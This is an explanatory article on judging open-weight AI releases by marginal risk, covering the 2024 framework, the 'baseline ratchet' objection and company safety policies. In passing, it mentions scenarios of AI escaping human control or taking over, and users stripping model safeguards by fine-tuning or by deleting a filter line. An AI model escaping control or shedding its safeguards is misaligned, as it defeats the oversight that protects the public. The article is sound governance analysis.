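# Objections to judging open-weight AI releases by marginal risk, and the replies

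## What marginal-risk assessment is and who objects to it

Marginal-risk assessment judges how much danger the release of an AI model adds to the danger that exists without it. People use it mainly in the debate over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Supporters of open release favour the method because it separates what a new model contributes from what search engines, older software and rival models already make possible. People who want developers to withhold the weights of the most capable models object that the method can be used to justify a series of irreversible releases because each one adds only a little danger.

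### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run it on their own or rented hardware. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight models. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, so users reach them only through a service, where the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for models whose developers also publish training data and code, though much of the older literature uses it for any model with public weights.

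*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models: more people can get them, users can alter them more deeply, they run on local hardware, developers cannot rescind access, and developers cannot monitor use. These properties create both benefits and risks. For example, a hospital can use such a model without sending patient records to an outside company, but a scammer can also use it without the developer monitoring them.

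Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. These models generally trail the best American closed models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put that lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

### Risk relative to a baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk of some harm, whatever its source. Marginal risk is a difference:

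marginal risk = risk with the model released − risk under the baseline

The baseline is an explicit description of the world without the release. Suppose analysts expect 100 successful attacks in a year without a given model and 103 with it. The absolute risk is 103 attacks and the marginal risk is 3. "Marginal" here means additional, whether the addition is small or large. The researchers who proposed the framework had to explain this to readers who took the phrase to mean that open models carry little risk.

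The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the internet, an open model that repeats information from Wikipedia adds almost no risk. Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, including a restricted release of the same model, for instance through a paid service. That comparison is closest to the choice a developer faces. It also requires the analyst to check how well the service's safeguards work rather than assume, as many people do, that a closed release is safe. A separate dispute is whether the baseline should stay at a fixed date or move as new models appear, and the argument about small increases in risk accumulating depends on which is chosen.

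### The six steps of the 2024 framework

The framework came out of a policy dispute. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The same month, MIT researchers published a study of what open models reveal about pandemic pathogens and urged policymakers to stop such weights from spreading. They had not compared the models' answers with what a person can find online. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), the article published alongside the framework, calls this failing a cautionary tale. Two later trials made the comparison and found no significant advantage from using a model. By December 2023, Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* had called marginal risk the critical question and the evidence on it quite limited.

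The full framework followed in February 2024. Its 25 authors came from 16 organisations, among them universities and also Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish open models or host them. They adapted it from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system, by what route, and what stands in the way. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out and specifies who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have very different means.
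2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm society already faces without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (criminal penalties for distributing certain material).
4. Gather evidence of marginal risk. Open models may duplicate an old danger, add one that present defences can handle, or add one that they cannot.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against whatever is new, including with the help of AI itself.
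6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

Much of this work concerns things other than the model. A language model can write a persuasive scam email, but the email still has to get past the spam filter and someone has to click on the link. A study that measures only the quality of the email leaves out these later steps between the model and the harm.

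### Seven studies, six of them incomplete

Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and marked whether it covered each step fully, partly or not at all. Only one study covered every step, and the gaps were worst at the fourth, where four of the seven offered no evidence.

| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | Main gap at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | None | Whether the emails get past existing filters |
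| Cyberattacks using malware | None | Comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Whether cheaper text has any effect, and what distributing it costs |
| Biological weapons | None | Comparison with information online |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Direct comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Sexual images made without consent | Partial | Comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
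| Child sexual abuse material | Full | None |

The complete study, by David Thiel and co-authors in 2023, shows what the framework requires. They first measured the baseline and found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, and explained why public weights make watermarking and monitoring hard. They then described the added harms, including new images of children who have already been abused and more work for the moderators and police who look for real victims.

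The count of six in seven is weaker evidence than it may seem. The team used one study to represent each kind of misuse, and did not require that study to have set out to compare open models with anything. They also stressed that a gap did not make a study wrong. A missing comparison leaves the marginal risk unknown rather than showing that it is low.

### Two worked cases

To show the steps in use, the team applied them to two threats and reached opposite verdicts.

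One case was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low. Attackers have long had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed inputs until it fails. Defenders run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose the whole system. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find vulnerabilities. They also doubted that closed models would stop attackers, because a request to find bugs in code looks much the same from a criminal as from an engineer. When given one real flaw, both ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 spotted it.

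That verdict assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will pay to use them, and that better models will not upset the balance between attack and defence. The verdict has held up less well than the framework around it. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting.

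The other case was digitally altered sexual images of people who had not consented to them. Here too, the harm came before open models, as people had used Photoshop and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with cruder techniques. But users can fine-tune an open model (train it a little further) to depict a specific person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise can use it. Developers of closed image models can enforce limits that users of open ones easily get around. Real incidents had already harmed people, and defence looked hard because many of these models run on a phone or laptop and copies are widespread. The team judged the marginal risk considerable.

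They still did not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. On this view, a high marginal risk identifies a problem but does not determine the remedy, and they thought it more practical to act against the specially tailored models and the platforms that spread the images. Stanford HAI had already pointed out that licensing rules for models trained with enormous computing power would miss this harm, because the image models behind it need far less.

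### What the framework leaves out

The authors say their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it provides no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and does not count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It also covers only known risks. It can show that developers, social media companies and hosting sites need to act together, but it cannot ensure that they will.

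A footnote also sets aside scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over, which the authors call speculative. Many advocates of restriction consider this a large omission, and the method may be hard to extend to cover such scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk first without language models and then with them, and it notes that scenarios of lost control over AI have no such baseline. Analysts can use past crime statistics to see how often people commit fraud without AI, but they have no comparable record for a takeover by AI.

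Official bodies adopted the approach anyway. The report that President Biden ordered from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, is built around marginal benefits as well as marginal risks, which fills one of the gaps. But most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against existing tools and closed models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria designed for such models. One family met all four, and most met none.

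### The case for restriction in 2023

The best-known early argument on the other side predates the framework. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) did not call any existing model too risky, and they believed that open release had so far done more good than harm. They worried about what would happen if future models matched or beat people across a broad range of cognitive tasks and could therefore help cause significant physical harm or disrupt key functions of society. They added that a model could be this dangerous even after others had overtaken it. They judge models by absolute capability, so a model can fail their test even if it adds little to what rivals already offer.

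They gave several reasons to expect that openness would help attackers more than defenders. Users can remove safeguards. For example, deleting one line of code switched off Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Users can also train models to have new dangerous abilities. Flaws in large models take a long time to study and are hard to fix. A developer who does find a fix cannot make anyone install it, and they wrote that a release has no "undo" function.

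Their five recommendations were less sweeping than critics of restriction sometimes suggest:

- Developers and governments should recognise that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least initially. Better defences might make the same models safe to publish later.
- Developers should decide only after a rigorous risk assessment, which must cover what others could make of the model by fine-tuning it.
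- Developers should consider alternatives that deliver some of the benefits of openness at lower risk.
- Standards bodies, developers and open-source communities should work out together which components of a model are safe to release.
- Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough, through liability law, licensing or fines.

The paper described several alternatives to publishing weights. In a staged release, the developer offers successively larger versions of a model through a service and watches for misuse before each step. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019, although it published the weights at each stage, and it found no evidence of misuse during the process. In a gated download, only vetted recipients get the weights. A research interface would let trusted outsiders fine-tune and probe a model that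 stays on the developer's machines. The paper also proposed independent audits before release and "safety bounties", payments to members of the public who report dangerous behaviour.

Seger and colleagues admitted that each of these has weaknesses. A developer that stages its release loses market share if competitors do not do the same. Gated weights can leak, as happened when Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and it was circulating freely within about a week. A company that picks its own auditors can pick friendly ones. An early bounty trial at OpenAI drew more than 1,500 submissions but found little that the company's own testers had missed.

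The two papers agree on more than the later dispute suggests, including that release is irreversible and that users can train safeguards away. They disagree about who must prove what. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added harm before governments burden open developers, while Seger and colleagues want developers of highly capable models to assess the danger before release and be willing to hold back. The choice between these positions therefore depends largely on whether the next generation of models will resemble the last, which neither paper could settle.

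### The objections, and who holds each side now

Advocates of restricted release make four main objections to judging a model by its marginal risk:

- Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a run of releases that each add little can produce a large total increase that no single assessment picks up.
- No one can recall published weights, so a developer who wrongly judges a release safe has no way to correct the mistake.
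- A comparison made on the day of release overlooks the stronger models already on the way.
- Users can strip out safeguards by fine-tuning, so tests of the model as published can understate what it will do in the wrong hands.

The 2023 paper already contained the points about recall, future models and fine-tuning. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a version of the complaint about the baseline, objecting that OpenAI had judged its open-weight model gpt-oss against a "moving target".

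In 2026 most of the industry supports openness, at least publicly. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity and that the world needs both open and closed frontier models (Fortune, 2026). Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Willison also highlights the letter's reply to the safety argument: closed models are not inherently safe either, since outsiders can breach or misuse them.

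Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), denied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had ever advocated a ban, and called open-weight models a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities. Like the 2023 condition, this one depends on a model's own capabilities, regardless of what rival models can do.

People in this debate do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of open weights. Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the 2023 paper and now at the Tony Blair Institute, told *MIT Technology Review* that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. The 2023 paper also counted wider control over AI among the benefits of openness, so she may not have changed her mind. Hedlin accepts that open weights pose distinctive safety problems and concludes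 that the United States should build safer open models of its own. Some of the people most worried about AI do not see open weights as the urgent problem. One of them, danielms, who discloses working for a company that serves such models, wants governments to halt frontier development and argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026) that they can do so without banning open weights.

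## The argument that small increases add up

Suppose developers may release any model that adds no more than a small amount to the existing risk of some harm. Each released model then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the total risk allowed rises a little with every release. This objection, the baseline ratchet, depends less than the other three on how dangerous today's models are, because it would apply to any product whose makers compared it only with the previous one.

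### The arithmetic

Write R₀ for the risk before a series of releases begins and Rₖ for the risk after release number k. The tolerance, d, is the most that a single release may add. Under a moving baseline, release k passes if

Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁ ≤ d

The total increase after n releases is the sum of the individual steps. No step is larger than d, so

Rₙ − R₀ ≤ n × d

The right-hand side grows for as long as releases continue. A fixed baseline instead compares every release with the starting point and sets a limit, L, on the total:

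Rₖ − R₀ ≤ L

In this example, one unit of risk is one extra successful attack a year, and every release adds exactly one unit. The tolerance is one unit and the fixed limit is five units.

| Release | Added by this release | Total if all go ahead | Moving baseline (d = 1) | Fixed baseline (L = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| 5th | 1 | 5 | Passes | Passes |
| 6th | 1 | 6 | Passes | Fails |
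| 10th | 1 | 10 | Passes | Fails |

The ten releases add 10 units and none of them fails the moving test. The fixed limit stops the sixth.

It also matters whether a rule states the tolerated increase in absolute terms or as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A percentage tolerance would also make the risk accumulate faster, since 5% of a larger total is a larger step. Starting from 100 attacks a year, ten releases that each add 5% bring the total to about 163, and the tenth adds almost 8.

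Small increases can add up without anyone knowingly accepting added risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that evaluators identify at least "substantial" increases in marginal risk, defined as those greater than detectable. Suppose an evaluation cannot detect an increase of less than 1 unit. Ten releases that each add 0.9 units would then raise the total by 9 units, even though each team of evaluators truthfully reported finding no difference.

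*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On a test of troubleshooting and hands-on know-how in biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models, and the leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The release looks like a very small step on that test, but the best models were also within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts. If expert scores are near the highest the test can measure, it can't show much further improvement, and near-equal scores from later models would be weak evidence that the risk had stayed flat.

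The inequality gives only a maximum, and the real total may be far lower. A step can even be negative, since defenders use open models too and may gain more from a release than attackers do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats society's ability to absorb harm as changing over time, so the same model can be too dangerous in one year and acceptable in another. After ten passes in a row, the total could therefore have risen by 10, stayed the same or fallen. The ratchet argument shows that nobody can tell from a record of passes which of these happened, and that somebody has to measure the total separately.

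The premise of this argument is now common ground. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a collaboration of more than 100 independent experts, warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase overall. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, repeated the point in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI.

Z.ai and Concordia advise developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends in capability have changed the threshold for release. Their own framework still allows some loosening of standards over time, because it ties the depth of evaluation to a model's position relative to the closed frontier. Releases ahead of the frontier get the most intensive checks, and those well below it get simplified ones. A level of ability that calls for intensive checks this year could therefore call for simplified ones once closed models have improved. The framework's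 "red lines", outcomes that the two organizations treat as unacceptable, limit this drift if developers can tell when a model has crossed one.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call fixed baselines "pre-AI" and moving baselines "post-AI". A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could let small increases in risk add up.

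They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that drive risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last is the most demanding, because a single developer cannot do much about a total that comes mostly from other people's models, and nobody can withdraw the open-weight ones. Developers would have to prepare mostly through better defences and agreements among themselves or governments.

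Fixed baselines exist in practice. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* quotes an OpenAI threshold based on whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats compared with the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, describes the trade-off in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could handicap a developer whose rivals have weaker safeguards. A moving baseline responds to events but allows "risk creep". The Forum left open which is better.

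A fixed date is also hard to use in practice. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared counterfactual baseline, which is often hard to establish. This gets harder as the fixed date gets older, because an analyst in 2026 has to estimate what attackers could do today if the models of the past three years had never appeared. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests comparing against standard tools such as internet search. It rejects comparing against every available model, since some widely copied models already lack adequate safeguards and can cause significant harm. But internet search is also changing as a baseline, because search engines now answer questions with AI.

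"Moving baseline" also covers several different rules. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes a company's own earlier systems or only its competitors'. If it includes the company's own, one developer can keep raising the baseline by itself, comparing each new model with its last. A company might also count systems that it expects rivals to release, and so justify its own release by risks that nobody has created yet. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

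The baseline can also rise suddenly. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which small increases accumulate unnoticed, from a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. The test constrains only developers who apply it, and it includes any risk that others have already added in the baseline. In the worked example, a developer that ignores the test might publish a model that adds 8 units at once. The next developer would then start from 8, add 1 and pass.

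Ordinary risk management tries to prevent this by fixing the criteria first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses any, and later compares its findings with those criteria. The paper gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A goal of that kind stays the same even if a competitor's safety record worsens.

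### Smaller steps and more developers

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, makes the bluntest version of the objection in *Marginal risk is BS*, a blog post that also appeared on the forum LessWrong. He objects to the acceptance of marginal risk as a standard concept in AI policy, and he is writing about frontier developers in general, whether or not they publish weights.

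Krueger argues that a developer can pass the marginal-risk test by taking smaller steps at the same pace. If the tolerance is 1 unit of added risk, a model that adds 5 units fails. But if the developer publishes four intermediate versions first, each of the five releases adds 1 unit and passes, and the world ends up with the same model on the same date. A company that updates its models often for commercial reasons gets the same result without trying to evade the test. Krueger mentions a possible repair, a limit on how fast marginal risk may rise, and says he has not seen anyone propose it. A cap of 2 units a year would make splitting a release pointless. It would slow the accumulation of risk but not stop it, because ten years would still allow 20 units.

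He adds that the number of developers multiplies the rate. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. A cap on the rate would therefore have to cover all the companies jointly, and no single company can administer that. The calculation assumes that the companies' contributions add together, which a commenter on the post challenged.

Krueger had written that, with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should naively be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total risk of human extinction is intolerable, he argued, dividing it by ten is unlikely to make it tolerable. The commenter replied with a deliberately simplified model. Each developer independently has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, an AI able to kill everyone. There is a 10% chance that the first one built is aligned well enough not to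 do so, in which case it also prevents later disasters. The chance of doom with n developers is then

0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance of doom | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total, whereas Krueger's estimate implied a third. Krueger agreed that the analysis had been too naive and said he would edit the post. He accepted that the harms overlap when several developers could each cause the same catastrophe, and correctly added that his estimate works better when the individual risks are small. If each of three developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the third raises the total from 1.99% to 2.97%, so it adds almost exactly a third of the new total.

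The counterexample corrects Krueger's arithmetic but does not refute his main complaint. A rule that tolerated increases of up to three percentage points would let the third developer go ahead in a world with an 89% chance of doom. That developer's contribution is small because the first two have already made doom so likely. The steps shrink towards zero and the total never passes 90%, so n × d greatly overstates the growth here, but the total risk is still very high. The commenter also conceded that this calculation ignores the chance that developers coordinate, and the greater likelihood that one of them defects when there are more of them.

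### Whether other fields accept the excuse

Krueger makes the moral argument that people do not normally excuse dangerous conduct just because others behave as dangerously. He imagines a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that this would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were equally careless.

Few people would disagree, but the example is a poor test of marginal risk. Two careless laboratories together create a 1.99% chance of a pandemic each month, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points, nearly the full point it would add alone. Anyone assessing marginal risk correctly would therefore condemn the second laboratory. They would excuse a dangerous actor only when the harm would happen anyway, as it might if the second laboratory merely published a recipe that the first had already put online.

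Williams and colleagues give an analogous case in which a worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that taking precautions would have changed nothing, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused the disease. Some courts hold every owner liable anyway, setting aside the usual requirement that the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct. Otherwise, five companies could together cause a death and none of them would be responsible for it.

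The brief also describes it as hard to imagine an airline regulator letting a company weaken its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. It does give one partial precedent for marginal-risk reasoning, from biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes consider the added risk of another doing so low, while research on a novel pathogen is harder to justify. However, those laboratories work under far stricter oversight than frontier AI developers do.

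### When a release adds nothing

The ratchet argument applies only to releases that add some risk. If a new model only duplicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, then Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁ = 0, and a thousand such releases still add nothing. This is the best reply open developers have, and it probably covers a large share of what they publish, because many open-weight models are smaller or later versions of something anyone could already download.

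Whether a particular model is a duplicate in this sense is an empirical question. The GovAI brief gives three conditions under which a company could weaken its safeguards to match an equally capable rival without raising the total risk of misuse: misusers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two together. Williams and colleagues call the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, and they do not claim that the list is complete. The same conditions apply to a new open-weight release, though they are not equally plausible in that case.

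Whether a release makes misusers more aware of what is available depends on how well known the earlier models are. A criminal looking for an unrestricted model can easily find the popular open-weight ones, so a similar model from an equally prominent developer doesn't add to that awareness. But if the earlier model is obscure, or few people know what it can do, misusers may be relying on a famous but weaker one. A well-known company that releases an equivalent of the obscure model then gives them a better model than the one they were using.

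Switching between two open-weight models of similar size is easy because the same software usually runs both. Switching can be hard when the existing model is closed, because a misuser has to get past its safeguards and risks losing the account. An open-weight model of equal ability may therefore add considerable risk without adding any new capability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A smaller model with the same dangerous ability would reach people who lack those resources. But the framework also notes that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, which makes switching easier for everyone else.

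The condition about combining models is the most doubtful for open weights. Two models with somewhat different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone, and a person who has both sets of weights can combine them in more ways than a customer of two closed services can. That person can run the models side by side without a provider monitoring their use, train one on the other's outputs, or sometimes merge the weights. A new model that is no better than its rivals on average could still supply the one ability they lack.

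An estimate of zero marginal risk is most reliable when the earlier model is also open-weight, at least as capable at the harmful task, as easy to run and as well known, and when the new model has no strengths that complement the earlier model's. Comparing average benchmark scores tests very few of these conditions.

The reply also applies only to misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, tend to increase with the number of people who use unsafe models. An equivalent model adds accidents if it brings in new users, but may add none if it only takes users from a rival. The risks from different models could overlap even less for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could roughly double the overall chance.

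### Harm that withholding would not prevent

Defenders of the moving baseline have a strong objection to the fixed one, which is that it counts risk from other developers' earlier releases against a new model. Suppose existing open-weight models have already raised the risk 6 units above its 2023 level, and a developer has built an exact equivalent. Measured against 2023, the new model scores 6 and fails a limit of 5. If the developer withholds it, the risk stays the same and users lose whatever benefit the model offered.

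This seems like a good reason to release that particular model, but it is a much weaker reason for the industry to measure only increments. If every developer had observed the limit from the start, the total would have stopped at 5, and the later developer could not have argued that it was already at 6. The asbestos cases rest on similar reasoning, since a rule that holds every owner responsible gives all of them a reason to take precautions, even where one owner's precautions would save nobody. Krueger makes the same point about cooperation when he says he objects more to a policy that leaves everyone facing unacceptable risks than to any individual choice.

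Marginal risk and total risk also inform different decisions. Marginal risk indicates what withholding one model would achieve, while total risk indicates whether society needs stronger defences or a rule that binds every developer at once. A government that looked only at marginal risk would miss small increases adding up, and one that looked only at total risk could block a model that adds no risk to what is already available. Requiring both estimates for each release would avoid these mistakes. If total risk exceeded a set limit, a rule could still allow true duplicates while blocking any model that raised the total further. The rule would still need someone to set the limit and someone able to estimate total risk well enough to enforce it.

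### The European transport rule

Comparing new products with existing ones has a precedent in European transport regulation. Williams and colleagues cite a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. GAMAB uses a moving baseline, as the defenders of marginal risk do, but it allows no increase in risk. In the notation above, Rₖ can never exceed Rₖ₋₁. Each safer system therefore tightens the standard for the next.

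New transport systems also often replace old ones. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of comparison to an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system, and requires an improvement without added risk. Once replaced, the old process no longer contributes any risk. A new open-weight model, by contrast, joins the earlier ones, which remain available to anyone who has kept a copy. Even a safer model does not remove the danger from its predecessor unless misusers abandon the older one, and they have no reason to if it serves them better.

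The transport analogy is also limited in the other direction, because a new railway line that is exactly as safe as the old ones can still add accidents by carrying more passengers. A rule about the safety of each system therefore does not by itself cap the total. But a developer who cites transport as a precedent for comparing models with what is already available would be accepting a stricter rule than the fixed baseline in the worked example. The transport rule has a tolerance of zero, so it would have stopped the first of the five releases that the baseline allowed, each of which added a unit of risk.

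## What company policies and release decisions show

Several AI companies have policies that let them lower their safeguards after a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones, which is the opposite direction to the European transport rule. Williams and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. At least six of the thirteen organisations take rivals' models into account, explicitly or by implication: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

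Under these policies, a company can cite the weak safeguards on a rival's open-weight model to justify weaker safeguards on its own closed model. It can also use the same kind of comparison to support publishing its own weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### The clauses in 2025

| Company | Version | How rivals' models enter the assessment | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability, its two upper danger levels, without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, public acknowledgement, and safeguards that stay stronger than the rival's |
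| Anthropic | May 2025 | It may lower safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures | Acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower security if public models of similar ability have weaker security | None |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if an attack would not happen without that particular model | None |
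| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic each set a standard for their safeguards and then described when they might depart from it. Meta and Microsoft built a comparison with what is already available into how they measure risk, which is harder for outsiders to notice. Under Meta's test, a model that only equalled one already available could not count as critical, because an attacker could use the other model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied this in practice. Amazon's wording is even vaguer. Amazon considers whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search, but does not say whether those tools include other models.

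All six companies introduced these clauses, or broadened existing ones, between October 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause. When OpenAI added one, its short public version, "we may adjust our requirements", drew criticism within a day (Fortune, 2025).

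### What Anthropic, Google and Meta changed in 2026

Three of the companies have since revised their frameworks, and they did not all move the same way.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped the 2025 clause. The version that took effect on 8 July (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It describes the old policy as a promise to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did, but this description omits the old policy's exception.

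Anthropic now has formal rules for decisions that rely on marginal risk. They apply when the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because its own contribution is small. It must then publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its judgment, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and one designated officer decide.

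Anthropic also kept a fixed baseline for one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, which it defines by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Rivals' later releases therefore can't make a model look less dangerous on that test, although they can still influence whether Anthropic goes ahead.

The new policy also uses comparisons with rivals to tighten standards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such a case, it promises to match or exceed their efforts. Both promises depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. In his critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi concludes that the company is "basically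 giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments it finds reasonable, though he credits Anthropic with saying so openly.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, lists rivals' capabilities and safeguards among the things the company considers when deciding whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. For example, if similarly capable models have few safeguards, Google says the marginal risk from its own release "is likely low". The passage does not require Google to announce that it has relied on this argument. Google does not list the same consideration for models that could dangerously accelerate AI research, which makes sense because the risks of losing control of different models can add up.

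Google's framework also allows for open release. A model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds would normally need a specified level of security against theft. Google may accept less security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, provided the remaining risk of misuse is also acceptable.

Meta moved partly the other way. Its earlier *Frontier AI Framework* based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, bases them instead on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. If it would, Meta must reduce the risk before deployment, even if other models could contribute as much. The word "uniquely" remains only in part of the definition of the highest risk level.

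Meta also changed the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum had described Meta's test of whether an outcome is "net new" as a comparison with all existing tools, including other frontier models. Meta's 2026 definition instead uses what people could achieve without general-purpose AI as the baseline. A rival's release can therefore no longer remove an outcome from Meta's list, which eliminates one way the baseline ratchet could operate.

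### Three judgments that are easy to get wrong

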